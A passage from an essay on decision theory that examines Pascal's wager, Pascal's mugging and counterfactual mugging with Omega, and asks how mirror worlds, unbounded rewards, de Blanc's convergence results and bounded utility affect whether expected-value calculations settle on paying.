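Infinite rewards cancel too easily in Martin's table. Since ∞ × p is infinite for every positive p, he would get the same result if God were a million times as likely as the Perverse Master. Strictly, that result is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, not zero. Omega's reward is finite, so the weights matter, and a No-mega with a millionth of Omega's weight would make no difference.

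The philosopher George Schlesinger tried to give the weights a role in the wager too. He proposed that when several options have infinite expected value, you should bet on the most probable reward. In 1989 he and William Lycan argued that Pascal's God is more probable than the rivals because he is simpler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they start from how scientists choose the simplest theory that fits their data. They argue that the idea of an absolutely perfect being implies all the other properties people traditionally ascribe to God, whereas a rival god needs further details.

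That argument resembles the claim that No-mega needs a longer description than Omega. It has the same weakness, because "absolutely perfect" may be short in English but long in another language. One might also describe the Perverse Master by taking the description of God and adding a few words that reverse the rule for rewards. *Betting on God* (1999) argues that Lycan and Schlesinger's strategy fails, but claims to solve the many-gods problem another way.

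In Nesov's puzzle, you also have evidence that Pascal lacks, because you have met Omega and Nesov stipulates that it is honest. Pascal says that reason can decide nothing about God's existence, which makes it hard for him to dismiss the Perverse Master. But an updateless agent sets aside its meeting with Omega, so its position is closer to Pascal's than it first appears.

An updateful agent might accept Pascal's wager, since nothing it has seen rules out God, but no reward in the heads world could make it pay Omega, because it has ruled that world out. Very large rewards are a problem only for agents that still give some weight to the worlds where predictors hand them out.

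### One part in a billion

Martin concedes in a footnote that his argument doesn't work in exactly the same way for finite rewards, but he says that a slight modification would repair it. Suppose we replace every infinite reward or punishment in his table with a finite amount R. Believing in God is then better if

2R(p₁ − p₂) > (y + z)p₃.

If R is a million times y + z and p₃ is close to 1, God needs to be more probable than the Perverse Master by only about one in two million. The larger the reward, the more exactly the two probabilities must match for unbelief to remain the better choice.

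The same is true of Omega. Suppose Omega's heads world and its mirror differ in weight by one part in a billion, and the reward is a trillion dollars. If w is the smaller weight, the difference is w × 10⁻⁹, and multiplying it by the reward gives $1,000 × w. The world where Omega asks for $100 also has weight of about w, so paying costs about $100 × w. If Omega's heads world is heavier than its mirror, you should pay. The table gives the advantage of paying over refusing in dollars per unit of w.

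| Reward | Value of the extra billionth | Advantage of paying if Omega's world is heavier | Advantage of paying if the mirror world is heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0.00001 | −$100 | −$100 |
| $1 billion | $1 | −$99 | −$101 |
| $100 billion | $100 | $0 | −$200 |
| $1 trillion | $1,000 | $900 | −$1,100 |
| $1 quadrillion | $1 million | $999,900 | −$1,000,100 |

With Nesov's $10,000, a difference of one billionth between the weights is worth a thousandth of a cent, so you can treat them as equal. With a trillion dollars at stake, the same difference is worth $1,000, which is too much to ignore. Nobody can estimate the weight of a possible world to one part in a billion, so in practice you wouldn't know whether you were in the third column or the fourth.

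All these amounts are multiples of w, which may be tiny. Suppose w is 10⁻²⁰ and you would pay the $100 in a world you are sure is real. A difference of one part in a billion then outweighs the cost only if the reward exceeds 10³¹ dollars. Leftover differences between very improbable worlds can therefore dominate a decision only if rewards grow faster than weights shrink.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky argued in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that under the universal prior, the stakes in a hypothesis can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, but a short program can calculate it, so a world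 with that many victims doesn't need a long description. The prior probability of that world is very small, but multiplying it by the number of victims still gives an enormous expected number of deaths.

Yudkowsky thinks opposite possibilities cancel in Pascal's original wager, where one can argue that all the infinite rewards are the same size. But an AI that calculated with finite numbers would find some difference between the probability that paying saves the victims and the probability that paying kills them. However tiny, that difference would outweigh everything else the AI cared about once multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

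A commenter asked why refusing to pay the mugger should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause vast suffering, if the beings who run our simulation have strange enough programming, but nobody avoids typing it. Someone replied that the mugger has said what he will do, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others doubted that we can infer much from experience with people about a being from outside the Matrix, or about anyone with such an obvious motive to lie. These arguments shift the balance between the two possibilities, but none shows that they cancel exactly.

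In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun makes Pascal an offer instead of a threat, so Pascal can't dismiss him by adopting a policy of ignoring threats. The mugger promises that if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion and values the wallet at one happy day. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days for the loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

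Bostrom's characters never consider that someone might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. Let q be the probability that somebody would give him the same 1,000 quadrillion days for refusing. Handing it over is better if

(10⁻¹⁶ − q) × 10¹⁸ > 1,

which means that q must be below 99% of 10⁻¹⁶. By coincidence, this is the same break-even ratio as in Nesov's puzzle. If the mugger makes his offer a thousand times larger, the ratio rises to 99.999%. The mugger says that his word should count at least a little in his favour, and with a large enough offer, a little is all he needs.

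Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue and defend a "many muggers" reply modelled on the many-gods objection. A stranger points out that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he declined. The mugger has drawn attention only to the remote possibilities that favour accepting. Pascal may disregard the offer once he notices that refusing could bring equally probable rewards.

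They also deny that the mugger's promise is evidence that he will deliver. Someone with unlimited powers would have little need for a wallet, so the attempted mugging is evidence that he has no such powers. But this evidence could upset the balance they rely on between the chance that the mugger will deliver and the chance that someone will reward refusal. If it lowers the first to 90% of the second, the difference is worth ten happy days to Pascal. He should then be willing to give up several times the value of his wallet to be able to refuse.

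Hiller and Hasan's stranger admits that if the two sets of possibilities didn't have equal expected value, Pascal might have to accept the offer. He claims only that Pascal has no reason to favour either set. That may justify treating them as equal when Pascal knows nothing that distinguishes them, but it wouldn't justify ignoring an offer from a predictor known to be honest.

### When the expected value doesn't exist

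So far each reward has been a fixed finite number. If rewards have no upper limit, the sum over possible worlds may be undefined. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a result of this kind for an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations. Each probability must be at least some positive number that a program can calculate from the hypothesis's place in a list of programs. The universal prior satisfies this condition, because the length of any program for a world sets a minimum weight for that world.

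The agent's utility function must also be unbounded, and its absolute value must never fall below that of some unbounded computable function. Under these conditions, the expected utility of any act the agent hasn't already tried is undefined.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous outputs. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in a list of all programs produces on a given input. No program can calculate B, and B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including the reciprocal of the minimum probability. De Blanc can therefore construct infinitely many hypotheses whose utility is at least 1 divided by their probability. Each one contributes a term of size 1 or more to the expected utility, so the sum does not converge in any order. For a computable utility function, expected utilities therefore converge only if the function is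 bounded.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends this to agents that act and observe repeatedly and care about the whole sequence of their perceptions. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined.

This second result covers policies that an agent evaluates before observing anything, as an updateless agent does. What happens in de Blanc's worlds depends on the agent's actions rather than on predictions of them, but adding worlds with predictors wouldn't remove the terms that prevent the expected-utility sum from converging.

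Some decision theorists avoid undefined totals by comparing two options world by world and taking the expected value of the difference. Worlds where your choice doesn't matter then add nothing to the result. But your choice matters in every world where Omega or No-mega rewards it, and if their rewards are unlimited, so are the differences.

### Pairing each world with its mirror

An infinite sum can appear to have a value merely because of how we arrange its terms, so mirror worlds may not fix the calculation even though each pair adds up to zero.

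Suppose that for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a world Pₙ gives $2ⁿ⁺¹ to payers and its mirror Rₙ gives the same amount to refusers. Each has a weight of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so all the weights together add up to 1. Every P world then adds $1 to the case for paying, and every R world takes $1 away. If we list each world next to its mirror, the sum is

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

If we group each P with its mirror R, we get (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0. But if we set P₁ aside and group each R with the next P, we get 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1. Without grouping, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

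Martin's defence of his argument has this problem. He considers a believer who answers the Perverse Master by adding another god whose rewards aren't cancelled. Martin replies that the unbeliever can always add another being to cancel those rewards, so everything cancels in the long run. But the total returns to zero only after the unbeliever's moves. It favours belief again after each of the believer's moves, and because the exchange never ends, neither result is final.

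The difficulty remains even when the running total does settle down. Divide the rewards in Pₙ and Rₙ by n, so that each world contributes 1/n dollars for or against paying. Listing each world next to its mirror gives

1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/3 + …,

which converges to 0. Now list two P worlds for every R world:

1 + 1/2 − 1 + 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/2 + …

After N rounds, the first 2N of the P worlds and the first N of the R worlds have appeared. The first N of each cancel, leaving 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(2N), which approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Both sums contain the same terms, but if the expected cost of paying is 50 cents, their order determines whether you should pay.

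| Order of the worlds | Total for paying | After the 50-cent cost | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One P, then one R | $0 | −$0.50 | Refuse |
| Two P, then one R | $0.69 | $0.19 | Pay |
| One P, then two R | −$0.69 | −$1.19 | Refuse |

Adding the terms in a different order can give any total. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent. It converges in some orders, but only because positive and negative terms offset each other, and the sizes of the terms add up to infinity. When the sizes have a finite sum, the order makes no difference. The sum is always finite when rewards have an upper limit, so the earlier calculations with $10,000 still hold.

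Unlike the earlier lists of unweighted worlds, these series give every world a definite weight, and yet the order still matters.

Pairing each world with its mirror is an additional rule for making decisions, and it doesn't follow from the weights and rewards. You could defend it as the natural way to respect the symmetry between the worlds, and the argument from duals in the 2010 open thread pairs predictors like this. But the rule works only if the symmetry is perfect. If every R world in the first series had a billionth less weight than its P world, each pair would leave a billionth of a dollar in favour of paying, and the total over infinitely many pairs would be infinite.

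### Bounded utility and other remedies

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, which keeps the utility of every outcome between two fixed limits. Expected utilities then always exist and don't depend on the order in which the worlds are added up. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument for accepting a bound. Without one, however small the chance of winning, some prize would be good enough to make you give up a long and happy life for the gamble.

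Leftover differences can still matter even if there is a limit on how much a reward can be worth. If Omega's world and its mirror differ by one part in a billion and paying costs $100, the difference can still determine whether to pay unless the limit is below the value of $100 billion. Bostrom's Pascal would refuse if no reward could be worth more than a quadrillion happy days, since a chance of one in 10 quadrillion would then be worth at most a tenth of a day. With a limit of 1,000 quadrillion days, he would still hand over his wallet. But a low limit has the unattractive consequence that Pascal, once sure of a quadrillion happy days, would give nothing for a second quadrillion.

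Another approach is to make the probability of a reward fall as the reward grows. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal reasons this way early in Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal considers the mugger much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100, and the mugger doesn't object. Someone with limited resources is indeed less likely to deliver a larger sum, but the universal prior also includes worlds with unlimited resources.

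In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal first sets the chance of receiving x promised days at

1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

No single promise is then worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger responds by introducing his boss, who has arranged for 2ˣ other muggers to make the same promise silently. Pascal had put the chance that a promise of x days would be kept at 1/2ˣ, so the extra muggers exactly offset that factor and his expected gain becomes infinite. He finds the story so hard to believe that he divides the gain by 1,000 quadrillion, but it is still infinite. He can make it finite by replacing x with 2ˣ in his formula, but he admits that he has no independent reason to.

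For the expected reward to converge, probabilities must fall faster than rewards grow. If they fall only as fast, each world still adds or subtracts a full dollar, as in the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1. De Blanc's theorem shows that to guarantee a fast enough fall for every unbounded computable utility function, an agent would have to exclude some computable worlds or give up the computable minimum on their weights. In either case it would no longer be using the universal prior.

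Yudkowsky considers penalising worlds that need a great deal of computation, which would make the existence of 3↑↑↑↑3 victims extremely improbable. He calls this a hack and doubts it is true, since it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. A penalty based on the size of the reward would still not change the ratio between the probabilities of Omega's world and its mirror.

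You could also ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold, but then your decision depends on how finely you divide the possibilities. Suppose you ignore anything less likely than one in a million. Suppose also that Omega's heads world has a probability of one in a thousand, and so do the No-mega worlds combined. If you treat No-mega as a single possibility, it cancels Omega's reward and you refuse. If you divide it into 10,000 equally likely varieties, each has a probability of one in 10 million, so you ignore them all and pay Omega.

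Hiller and Hasan make the same objection with a mugger who might knock Pascal out at any of a huge number of instants. The chance of a blow at any particular instant is negligible, but Pascal should still step back. They conclude that a small probability is never a sufficient reason to ignore a possibility, and that there must also be a matching possibility on the other side. This brings back the question of how exact the match has to be.

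*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. An agent comparing Omega with a mirror world would certainly make such mistakes. If it thought its errors were equally likely to favour either world, its best estimate of the difference in weight would be zero, and it would refuse to pay because of the cost. But with a trillion dollars at stake, it would pay if it thought its errors understated Omega's weight by more than one part in ten billion on average.
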